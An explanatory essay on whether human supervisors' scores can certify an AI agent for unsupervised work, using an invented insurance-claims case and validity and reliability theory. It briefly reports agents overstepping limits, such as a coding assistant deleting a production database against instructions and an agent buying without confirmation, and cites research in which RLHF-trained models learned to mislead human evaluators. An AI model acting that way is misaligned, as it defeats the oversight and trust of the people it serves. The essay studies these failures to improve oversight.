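# Validity of human supervisors' ratings as evidence of AI agent competence in deployment

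## What is being rated and what the rating is meant to prove

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as databases, email and payment software. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions. Organisations that use agents often appoint human supervisors, who score what the agents produce. Managers then treat the scores as evidence when they decide how much an agent may do without a check. The question of whether scores can support such decisions is much older than AI and comes from educational and psychological testing, where examiners have long had to justify awarding licences or university places on the basis of exam marks.

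Suppose an insurer uses an agent for household claims. (The case and its figures are invented.) The agent reads each claim form, looks up the customer's policy, works out what the firm owes, and drafts a letter with a payment attached. A manager who has run the office for years but has never assessed a claim reads the letter and the sum before they go out. The manager scores each draft from 1 (unusable) to 5 (nothing to change), then corrects whatever looks wrong. After a month, the 400 scores average 4.4, and the directors want to stop the checking.

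### Competence, satisfaction and trust

The directors need to know how competent the agent is, meaning how well it performs over a stated family of tasks, including the claims that nobody scored. The 4.4 may instead reflect the manager's satisfaction with drafts that arrive quickly and in the house style, or the manager's trust, meaning a willingness to let a draft go out unread. Both can easily differ from competence. A courteous letter that pays a claim the policy excludes can earn a 5, and a blunt letter with the right sum can earn a 3. Trust can also grow merely because no complaints have come back, which is poor evidence in insurance because customers who are paid too much seldom complain.

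Researchers face the same ambiguity when they look for something to check their measures against. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a scheme for grading how well developers have engineered an agent, describes an earlier framework called CLEAR that combines cost, speed, efficacy, assurance and reliability into one score. That score correlated at 0.83 with the deployment-readiness ratings of 15 people who lead deployments in companies, while task accuracy alone correlated at 0.41. The score evidently captures what such people look for before they release an agent. But a readiness rating is itself an opinion, and the correlation would be just as high if the 15 leads shared a mistaken idea of what makes an agent safe to release.

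### The steps from a score to a certificate

Certification is a decision, based on evidence, that an agent meets a stated standard for stated work. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the joint standards of three American professional bodies for education, psychology and measurement. Those standards attach validity to the interpretations and proposed uses of scores, so on this view no rating form is valid in itself.

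Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who train doctors, illustrate the point with a blood test. Measurements of prostate-specific antigen are highly repeatable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors stopped recommending the test widely for screening, because many healthy men have raised levels and treating the cancers it reveals often brings no benefit. The test is still useful for following a cancer after diagnosis. Similarly, the manager's scores could be good evidence for improving the tone of the letters but poor evidence for abolishing the check. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, another medical paper, gives an example closer to the insurer's problem. Evidence that an examination identifies students fit to pass a paediatrics placement does not justify using it to license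 residents to practise independently.

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, turned this idea into a practical method in papers published between 1992 and 2013. He asks the people who run an assessment to write out in advance the whole argument from the observed performance to the decision, including the assumptions behind each step. They then validate the assessment by testing those assumptions, and Cook and Hatala advise starting with the most doubtful. The argument has four steps, which Kane calls inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

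The scoring inference is the step from a piece of work to a number. For the insurer, this means inferring from a 5 on a claim that the agent handled that claim well. The inference fails if the supervisor cannot recognise an error or never sees the part of the work that contains it. The manager reads a letter and a sum, and neither shows whether the agent opened the right version of the policy. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in automatic grading. It reviews the test code for all 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work, and finds that in 13 of them a submission could alter established content from the source data and still pass every test. One task requires the agent to upload a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place,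 but none compares the rows with the original list. Three scripts with altered data passed all six tests, and adding one check was enough to fail them. A manager's rating likewise gives no information about parts of the work that the manager did not check.

The generalisation inference extends the average from the scored claims to all claims of that kind, and from this manager to others who might have scored them. It would fail if, for example, two thirds of the month's claims were for broken windows, or if the manager were generous by temperament. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks and gives sufficient conditions for the same inference there: the test cases are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. An office is most likely to violate the first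 condition without noticing. If staff adjust the agent's instructions until it does well on a batch of claims, and then count the scores from that batch, the average reflects how well they tuned the agent to those claims.

The extrapolation inference runs from the conditions of scoring to the conditions of use. The insurer needs it even though the manager scored real claims, because the manager read every draft before it went out and the directors propose to send drafts that nobody has read. A wrong sum that is now corrected within an hour would then reach the customer, and perhaps also the file that the agent consults for that customer's next claim. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that internal assessments had judged capable and that then failed in use: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions,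 OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Three incidents don't establish a failure rate, but they do show that an agent can succeed in an internal assessment and still fail seriously outside it.

The decision inference runs from the agent's performance in use to what the firm should do. An error rate of 2% might be excellent for letters that ask for a missing photograph but intolerable for letters that refuse a claim after a fire. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that a decision rule reflect the value of the outcomes, treat subgroups fairly and not damage the wider system. An agent whose errors fall mostly on customers with poor English would fail the fairness requirement however good its average. Averages also hide how severe the errors are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score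 because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well. The directors could also choose to read only some drafts, such as one in ten or every draft above a certain sum.

Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for missing evidence for another. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that when evidence comes from different studies, as evidence about AI usually does, each study may be sound and yet together they may not support the conclusion. In one of its constructed cases, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the materials come with the question, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own materials. Neither study measured omissions, so both findings can be true even if a fifth of the final memos omit a controlling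 precedent. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination because the tools drew on authoritative databases, but Magesh et al. (2025) tested two vendors' tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for each.

Even studies of the same systems on the same cases can fail to combine. Write *B* for a system's benchmark score, *D* for the state of its draft (sound or defective) and *Z* for the state of the final work after a person has reviewed it. The quantity that a buyer wants is

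P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*), summed over the possible draft states *d*.

A study of human review usually supplies P(*Z* | *D*), the chance of a good or bad final result given the draft alone. This can safely replace the chance given both the draft and the benchmark score if the score adds no predictive information once the state of the draft is known. Reynolds gives a reason to doubt that condition. Weak systems may fail by inventing citations, which any reviewer catches, and strong systems by leaving out an authority that nothing in the draft points to. A 90% catch rate across all the systems would then overstate how well review protects against the best systems' errors. An insurer that multiplies a vendor's accuracy figure by the manager's supposed catch rate makes this mistake.

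Few rating schemes have evidence for the whole validity argument. Naik and colleagues apply Kane's inferences to their own ratings of 30 public agent projects. They have evidence for only parts of scoring and generalisation, and propose a study for the rest. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* reports similarly incomplete evidence for a checklist used to assess people who prepare a surgical robot. Agreement between independent raters supports generalisation, but the evidence for extrapolation is partial, and the checklist is fit for giving feedback but not yet for accreditation.

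### Why consistent scores can still be wrong

Reliability is the degree to which scores would come out the same if someone repeated the measurement. Classical test theory, the older statistical account of the matter, writes an observed score *X* as *T* + *E*. Here *T* is the average that the same procedure would give over endless repetitions, and *E* is the random departure from that average on the day. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from *T*:

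reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*).

The formula does not require *T* to be correct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, gives the example of a thermometer that is perfectly consistent but always reads two degrees too high.

Managers' ratings can be consistent but wrong, like the thermometer's readings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the insurer's policies exclude damage from slow leaks and the agent overlooks this exclusion. Among 100 water claims, 20 are for slow leaks, and the agent pays them all, with clear letters and correct arithmetic. Two managers who do not know about the exclusion score the 100 drafts separately. Their scores differ by at most a point on 96 drafts, and both give the slow-leak drafts a 5. When they repeat the exercise a month later, the averages barely change. A claims assessor then checks the files and finds 20 payments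 that the firm did not owe. The managers agreed on those 20 drafts because neither knew about the exclusion. Adding a third manager from the same office who also did not know about it would make the average more stable but would not reveal the errors.

Reliability is still necessary. If a manager gives the same draft a 5 on Monday and a 2 on Friday because the length of the queue changed, the score depends more on when the draft was reviewed than on its quality. As long as the errors are random, the correlation between the scores and any other measure of the work cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. Scores with a reliability of 0.25 can correlate at most 0.5 with the true quality of the work, even if the firm chose its questions well.

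How reliable a rating appears also depends on what changes when the rating is repeated, which a single reliability figure would not show. Naik and colleagues had language models judge the maturity of agent projects from their code and documents. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of 30 maturity levels stayed the same, compared with only 11 of 22 when the selection of evidence changed.

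The psychologist Lee Cronbach built generalisability theory on this observation. He published it with Rajaratnam and Gleser in 1963 as a liberalisation of reliability theory, and the three expanded it with Nanda into a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. The theory replaces the single error term *E* with separate sources of variation, called facets. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the task, the supervisor or the day. Investigators can use the theory to estimate how much each facet contributes, and so quantify the generalisation step in Kane's argument. Stanford AIMS Lab now teaches it for AI benchmarks, with models in place of examinees.

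Writing about agents uses the word reliability both in the test theorists' sense, as a property of scores, and in the engineers' sense, as a property of machines. Rabanser and colleagues use it in the engineers' sense, to mean that an agent behaves consistently, withstands disturbances, fails predictably and does limited harm when it fails. One of their measures of consistency runs each task several times, takes the task's success rate *p*, and averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. Two imaginary agents could both succeed 80% of the time and still differ on this measure. If one always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance of success on every task, its consistency is 0.36. A firm could stop giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but could do nothing similar for the second, which is equally likely to fail on any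 task. A supervisor's scores can be perfectly reliable in the test theorists' sense even when the agent being scored is erratic.

### Ranking agents or showing that one is good enough

Some decisions require only a ranking. If an insurer is choosing between two agents, a manager's generous scoring does no harm as long as it is equally generous to both. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the manager adds 0.6 of a point to every score, so agents worth 3.8 and 3.3 receive 4.4 and 3.9. The better agent still ranks first, but if the firm allows agents to work alone at 4.0 or above, that agent now passes when its true score of 3.8 should have failed it.

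ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to test image-recognition programs, shows that the two kinds of claim can differ in reliability. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives much stronger support to claims about which program is better than to claims about how often any of them errs. The directors have only one agent and are claiming that it meets a threshold, which is the kind of claim that did not hold on the new photographs.

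Published results for professional work are often comparative too. Hua and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 report on GDPval, a set of tasks from various occupations. Graders rated 47.6% of the outputs from Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer at the time, as good as or better than the work of industry experts. This figure does not measure how many of those outputs a client could have used without reading them first.

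### Writing the claim down

The directors might say the 4.4 rating should prove that "the claims agent is reliable and can work on its own." No observation could refute this, because it leaves open which claims the agent would handle, what counts as a mistake and how many mistakes are too many. Reynolds proposes that each empirical claim about an AI system specify five things: the object under evaluation, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

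Evaluators need to specify the object of the rating with particular care, because a model, the same model connected to a database, the complete agent with its scaffold, and an agent whose drafts a person corrects may all perform differently. A product name is not enough, since the vendor can change the underlying system. The population must be defined by a rule that determines which cases are included, because a label such as "household claims" covers both a cracked window and a burnt-out kitchen. For the outcome, Hua and colleagues suggest recording what the next person in the workflow needs from the finished work and comparing it with what the scoring checks. If the scoring omits something required by the instructions or by the claim about the agent, the evaluators must either add a check or narrow the claim.

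A testable version of the directors' claim might run as follows, with invented particulars:

> Claims agent 3.2 consists of this model with its present instructions, policy library and payment tool. It handles water-damage claims under £2,000 that arrive in English through the web form with a valid policy number. With nobody checking before payment, it makes a substantive error in fewer than 3 in 100 such claims between 1 April and 30 September. An error is substantive if the payment is wrong by more than £50, or if the letter relies on a clause that does not apply or overlooks one that does. Two claims assessors each review the full file independently and decide whether an error occurred.

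The firm should also set a rule for interpreting the results before anyone sees them. Reynolds gives the example of an imaginary Ontario law firm that tolerates defects in 3% of memos after lawyers have reviewed them. The firm counts its claim as supported if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3%, defeated if the lower bound is above 3%, and unresolved otherwise. It tests 200 memos for each type of request. One defect in 200 gives an upper bound of 2.35%, which supports the claim, while two give 3.11% and leave it unresolved. A different type of request produces 18 defects and a lower bound of 5.90%, which defeats the claim for that type regardless of the results for the first.

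Reynolds also treats a citation to a source that can't be found as a red line, which no number of good memos can offset. The insurer might set one at paying a claim on a lapsed policy. If a review of 200 claims found no such payment, the same calculation shows that the true rate could still be up to about 1.5%. The firm chooses both the 3% and the red line rather than deriving them from the data, and has to justify them by what errors cost its customers and itself.

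With the claim in this form, the directors can lay the month of scores beside it.

| Field | What the month of scores covered | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An agent whose instructions staff changed twice | Version 3.2, unchanged |
| Population | Whatever arrived, two thirds of it broken windows | Water-damage claims that meet the entry rule |
| Conditions | The manager read and corrected every draft | Payment without a check |
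| Outcome | The manager's score for the letter and the sum | Substantive errors, which assessors identify from the full file |
| Period | March | April to September |

No row matches. The insurer can narrow several of the gaps by freezing the version, sampling claims by the entry rule, having the manager score drafts without correcting them while a colleague holds back the payments, and testing again whenever a component changes. The gap in the outcome row is harder to close, because a manager who has never assessed a claim may look at the right draft under the right conditions and still not see that the policy excludes the claim.

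## What non-expert supervisors can and cannot judge

A manager who has never assessed a claim can still judge much of what the insurer's AI agent produces. The manager can check whether a letter has the right name, follows the house style and answers the customer's question, and whether the payment matches the sum in the letter. Other agents produce results that are just as easy to check, such as a meeting in a calendar or a web page that loads. In each case, the supervisor compares a visible result with a request they understand.

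The manager misses some errors for lack of knowledge and others for lack of time. Payments for slow leaks go unnoticed because the manager does not know the policy excludes them. Anyone in the office could check whether the agent opened the current edition of the policy by reading its log and comparing two dates, but the manager skips this check because it takes several minutes and hundreds of drafts are waiting. A claims assessor with thirty seconds per draft would miss the outdated edition too. An expert reviewer would help catch the wrongful payments, but catching an outdated edition requires only more time or a better view of what the agent did.

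### What lay people judge well and badly

Visible evidence makes judging easier even for experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, paid crowdworkers and several language models rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The experts agreed closely on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), because advice is visible in the text. They agreed much less on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). The crowdworkers agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, and tended to rate too generously.

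Lay people's accuracy varies widely across tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues recruited more than 420 lay people online for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* and collected three to five answers to each question in nine question sets. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly by a single person and by majority vote.

| Question set | One person | Majority vote |
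|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 77.8 | 83.3 |
| Web of Lies (detecting deception) | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 58.5 | 69.4 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 51.5 | 61.1 |
| SHADE-Arena (detecting sabotage by an agent) | 43.8 | 42.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 38.3 | 44.3 |
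| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning problems) | 24.0 | 29.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 9.5 | 12.5 |

On Hidden Agenda, the lay majority slightly outperformed the study's model, GPT-5-mini (81.7%). People were good at noticing attempts at manipulation, while the model was better at technical threats. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud but were weaker at spotting sabotage inside routine operations, where a deployed agent would have the most opportunity for it. Participants answered questions themselves rather than grading an agent's answers, so the figures indicate which subjects laypeople can handle, but not how many errors a supervisor would catch.

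The effort of inspection is clearest in web research. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) is a benchmark of 130 tasks in which an agent searches live websites and writes an answer with citations. When people did 30 of the tasks by hand, they spent an average of 18 minutes and visited 110 web pages per task, with as many as 375 pages for the longest. A supervisor checking the agent's answer can start from its citations but still has to open each one and compare it with the answer.

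People make mistakes in this checking even when they know what to look for. The benchmark's developers built automated judges that mark each answer against a list of small yes-or-no criteria. To audit the judges, one person who knew the criteria well repeated 720 of the checks, on 30 answers to 15 tasks. The person and the judges disagreed 35 times. An experienced developer of the judges reviewed these disagreements and attributed 27 to the person's mistakes, seven to the judges' mistakes, and one to sources that contradicted each other. The review thus found human errors in just under 4% of the checks, or almost one per answer. Because the reviewer examined only the disagreements, the audit could not detect errors that the person and the judges both made.

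### How wrong verdicts distort a pass rate

How much such mistakes distort a score depends on whether they are false passes, where the supervisor accepts wrong work, or false fails, where the supervisor rejects correct work. One can be much more common than the other. Supervisors who check only what is visible will often accept a defective draft but seldom reject a sound one.

Suppose that supervisors pass 95% of good work and 50% of bad work. (These figures, and the others about the insurer in this section, are invented.) The pass rate that the firm observes is then

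observed = 0.95 × true rate + 0.50 × (1 − true rate) = 0.50 + 0.45 × true rate.

An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks appears to succeed on 86%, and one that succeeds on 60% appears to succeed on 77%, so the difference between them shrinks from 20 points to 9. Of every 77 drafts that supervisors approve from the second agent, 20 are wrong, even though its score looks tolerable.

Anyone who knows the two passing rates can reverse the calculation by subtracting 0.50 and dividing by 0.45:

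true rate = (observed − 0.50) / 0.45.

If supervisors pass a share *a* of good work and a share *b* of bad work, the true share of good work is (observed pass rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). With *a* at 95% and *b* at 50%, an observed pass rate of 86% gives 0.36 / 0.45, or 80% good work, and an observed 77% gives 60%. When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula divides by zero, and the ratings provide no information about the agent, however many drafts the supervisors read.

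Lay ratings can also understate an agent's competence. With these figures, an agent that is right 98% of the time appears to be right only 94% of the time, because it produces so little bad work that false fails outnumber false passes. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 91%. The pass rate is too high below that point and too low above it, so lay ratings understate the difference between good and excellent agents, which a firm needs to know when it considers ending the check.

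Correcting the rate also magnifies its uncertainty. If supervisors pass 86% of 400 drafts, chance alone leaves a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, and dividing by 0.45 increases that to 7.6 points. The rates at which supervisors pass good and bad drafts are also uncertain, because they have to be estimated from drafts of known quality, which either an assessor has graded or the firm has planted errors in. If supervisors passed 20 of 40 bad drafts, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 35% to 65%. The observed 86% would correspond to a true rate of 85% if that share were 35%, and 70% if it were 65%. A small trial with planted errors can therefore show that a pass rate is inflated, but it can't provide a precise correction.

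The formula sometimes yields an impossible answer. For example, an observed pass rate of 97% would imply a true rate of 104%. Such a result suggests that the assumed passing rates do not fit these supervisors or these drafts, and the firm should measure those rates again rather than round the answer down to 100%.

A 50% rate of false passes is plausible, since experts did no better in a recent trial. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) presents an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the judge's scores and reasons and recorded how far they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original, and 26 of these planted errors remained after a later screening.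 The participants knew that the judge could be wrong and were told to verify its scores rather than copy them.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. They were somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest possible on a five-point scale. If supervisors had the same rates, passing 90% of an agent's correct work and 56% of its incorrect work, agents with true success rates of 80% and 60% would appear to succeed 83% and 76% of the time.

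The task was harder than it might be in an office because a planted error counted as caught only if the expert rated their agreement 1 or 2 out of 5, so a doubtful 3 counted as a miss. But it was also easier in two ways, because the participants had already watched and scored every video, and Dong and colleagues discarded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. A supervisor reading an unfamiliar policy has neither advantage. The experts were also checking another judge's marks rather than an agent's own work, so the 44% is a reason for caution about human checking in general, but not an estimate of the rate in the insurer's formula.

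### Agents whose mistakes look better

The correction assumes that supervisors pass bad work at the same rate for every agent. That fails if one agent's mistakes are harder to see. Imagine a second claims agent that writes more fluently and quotes policy clauses with more confidence, so that 70% of its bad work passes instead of 50%. It succeeds on 70% of claims, against 80% for the first agent. Its observed pass rate is

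0.95 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.875.

The weaker agent scores 87.5% and the better one 86%. Generous scoring now reverses the ranking because it favours the weaker agent. Applying the old correction to 87.5% gives an estimated true rate of 83%, which would give the directors statistical support for the wrong choice. They would need to estimate the false-pass rate separately for each agent, and again whenever either agent changes.

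Evaluators seem to respond to polish. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) put 23 prompts to four chatbots over three rounds. Three evaluators scored or annotated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one, and two analysts then studied the evaluators' comments. The evaluators tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant, and they seldom objected to padding. They rarely reported that one chatbot had recommended cherry-blossom festivals to a traveller who could only visit Japan after the blossom season.

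Some of the prompts asked about things that do not exist. When asked about changes in a fictitious UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported this speculation. Inexperience does not easily explain the omission, because all the participants were academics on the research team and knew the purpose of the experiment. However, the study had few participants and did not count the errors they caught and missed, so it can illustrate how false passes arise but cannot be used to estimate how often they do.

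*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, does report rates. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of output people approve of. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text. Ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. Each task used 250 questions. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward signals, so there are two comparisons for question answering and one for programming.

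| Task | False passes before training | After | All wrong verdicts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models had about seven billion parameters and are far weaker than present ones, so these rates are out of date. They still show that a rise from 50% to 70%, as in the insurer's case, is within the range researchers have measured.

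A more recent study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), compared lay and expert raters. It used GPT-5.6 to generate three replies to each post in which someone described something distressing: one with no special instruction, one in the role of a close friend and one in the role of a therapist. The friend replies more often endorsed the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist replies more often offered a different way of seeing it. This difference matters for a service that wants to avoid inflaming quarrels.

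Ninety-four lay raters gave the two roles nearly the same score for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. They also answered specific questions about what each reply did, and Chi and colleagues compared the majority answers with those of two clinically trained annotators. The lay majority detected 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators had marked (60%) and recognised its absence 86% of the time. For soothing, the majority detected 86% of the instances but recognised only 59% of the absences, so it often saw soothing where the annotators saw none.

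The comparison gives only a rough count of errors, because endorsement is sometimes appropriate, the two annotators agreed only moderately on endorsement, and with 30 instances the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Still, a specific question revealed part of the difference between the roles, while a general rating of helpfulness revealed none of it. The insurer's manager would similarly learn more from asking "Which clause does this payment rely on?" than from a general score out of 5, but might still accept the wrong clause.

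### When more raters help

Adding supervisors catches more errors only if they miss different ones. Suppose three supervisors each miss half of an agent's errors. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they all lack the same piece of knowledge, they miss the same half, and together they still miss 50%. Each supervisor's miss rate is the same in both cases, so to distinguish them, a firm has to give several supervisors the same set of known errors and check whether they miss the same ones.

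The benefit also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are good and 20 are bad, and each supervisor passes 95% of good drafts and 50% of bad ones. The expected results are as follows.

| Rule | Bad drafts caught, of 20 | Good drafts sent back, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 10 | 4 |
| Reject if any of three objects, independent mistakes | 17.5 | 11.4 |
| Reject if any of three objects, same blind spot | 10 | 11.4 |
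| Reject if two of three object, independent mistakes | 10 | 0.6 |

Rejecting a draft on a single objection catches most of the errors when the supervisors have different blind spots, but it nearly triples the number of good drafts that someone has to review again. If they share a blind spot but their false fails are independent, the rule produces the extra false fails without catching any more errors. A majority vote almost eliminates false fails but leaves the false-pass rate at exactly 50%. If each supervisor missed 70% of the errors, as with the more polished agent, a majority vote would raise the false-pass rate to 78%.

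Supervisors' blind spots usually overlap only in part. Suppose each supervisor in an office misses half of all errors, made up of 30% that nobody there could recognise and another 20% missed by chance. If three of them checked the work and any one could reject it, together they would miss about 32% of errors. Adding more colleagues from the same office could not bring that figure below 30%.

Xu and colleagues also got mixed results from majority votes. Voting raised accuracy by 11 points on FACTS Search and 10 on QuALITY, made no difference on Web of Lies, and lowered it slightly on SHADE-Arena, by a single question. It helped a little even on some sets where most individuals were wrong, such as GPQA Diamond, probably because wrong votes were split among several possible answers while right votes all went to one. When supervisors can only pass or fail a draft, there is only one wrong answer,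 so false passes add up instead of splitting.

Dong and colleagues found an error they had not planted in a video on meiosis, a type of cell division. The video placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, but the cell copies its DNA before division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video on their own, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error. If each expert had independently had an even chance of missing it, all 12 would have done so in only about one in 4,000 such cases. Their agreement is much easier to explain by their shared background, which was in teaching and not necessarily in cell biology.

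Help from an AI system can lead supervisors to miss some errors as well as catch others. Xu and colleagues took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right, but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Supervisors who all read the same AI-written summary before scoring are therefore less independent than those who do not, and more likely to pass the same mistake.

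The insurer would probably gain more from a colleague who knows the policy exclusions and another who reconciles payments than from two more general managers. Neither colleague needs to be able to assess a whole claim.

### Ruling out wrong answers

A lay supervisor's rejection can be better evidence than an approval. At the passing rates above, bad work is ten times as likely to fail as good work (50% against 5%), but good work is only 1.9 times as likely to pass as bad work (95% against 50%). A manager who knows nothing about insurance can correctly reject a letter addressed to the wrong person, but their approval mostly means that the letter had no errors a non-expert could see.

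*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure accuracy using specialists who can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer is assigned to a different specialist. For each question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer assigned to that specialist is correct. The reply either identifies the correct answer or rules out one option.

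Suppose the insurer's agent assigns each water claim to one of four causes: a burst pipe, a slow leak, a flood or a faulty appliance. A flood surveyor looks at a claim and says that it was not a flood. If the agent has chosen the right cause, it can't have chosen the one that the surveyor ruled out. If it has chosen one of the three wrong causes, there is a one-in-three chance that it picked the excluded one. The share of claims on which the agent picks an excluded cause is therefore a third of its error rate. Writing *q* for the share on which it avoids the excluded cause, and *A* for its accuracy, the general relation is

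*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

If the agent avoids the excluded cause on 95% of claims, its accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. No one needs to know the right cause of any claim to calculate this.

However, the organiser needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many exclusions to match the precision of a given number of fully correct answers. That is about 3.4 times as many for the water claims, but 71 times for an agent that chooses among 16 options and is right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues tried the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where the model's accuracy on the full set was 78.0%. Three trials with 300 exclusions each gave an average estimate of 77.0%, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 points when using 300 complete answers. Combining both kinds of judgment made the estimates steadier.

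The researchers generated the exclusions from known answers, so their simulated specialists made no mistakes. Real specialists would make some, and the formula multiplies the effect of those mistakes. If 2% of the insurer's exclusions wrongly ruled out the true cause, the estimated accuracy would fall from 85% to 80%. The organiser also has to choose the specialist at random, because the one-in-three chance no longer holds if the surveyor comments only on claims clearly unrelated to flooding.

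The method also requires a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can be put into this form. When a large software product fails, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs. The insurer could do the same for the cause of the damage or the clause that decides the claim, but not for the whole letter, which may go wrong in ways nobody has listed.

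## Collecting the ratings and correcting for strict and lenient raters

When the insurer's manager gives a draft by the claims agent a 4 out of 5, the reason could be a small mistake in the sum, a cold tone, or the manager's habit of never giving a 5. The directors cannot tell which from the score. A form with narrower questions would remove some of this ambiguity. Statistical correction can remove some of the rest, but only if different supervisors have scored some of the same work.

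Psychometricians, who study how to measure ability and performance, call such habits rater effects. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) defines severity as consistently scoring lower than other raters, whatever the quality of the work. Leniency is the opposite. A rater with central tendency keeps to the middle of the scale, for example by using only 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, which makes good and bad agents look alike. Halo occurs when a rater's general impression affects ratings that should be separate. For example, a rater who likes a letter's courteous tone may also give its arithmetic a high mark.

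### Choosing a scale

A pass/fail question works for anything a supervisor can check by looking, such as whether the payment in the letter matches the payment in the file. The directors can also calculate an error rate from the answers, which they can't do from an average rating of 4.4, and they need that rate if they want to claim fewer than 3 errors in 100.

Raters also tend to agree more when a scale has two levels than when it has five. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators labelled a language model's answers on a five-level rubric. Their agreement rose from about 0.5 to 0.68 when the researchers merged the levels into two, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) also used a two-level scale, chosen after a pilot study, for whether a reply was reasonable.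 Two levels record less detail, however, since a misspelt street name and a £5,000 overpayment each count as one fail.

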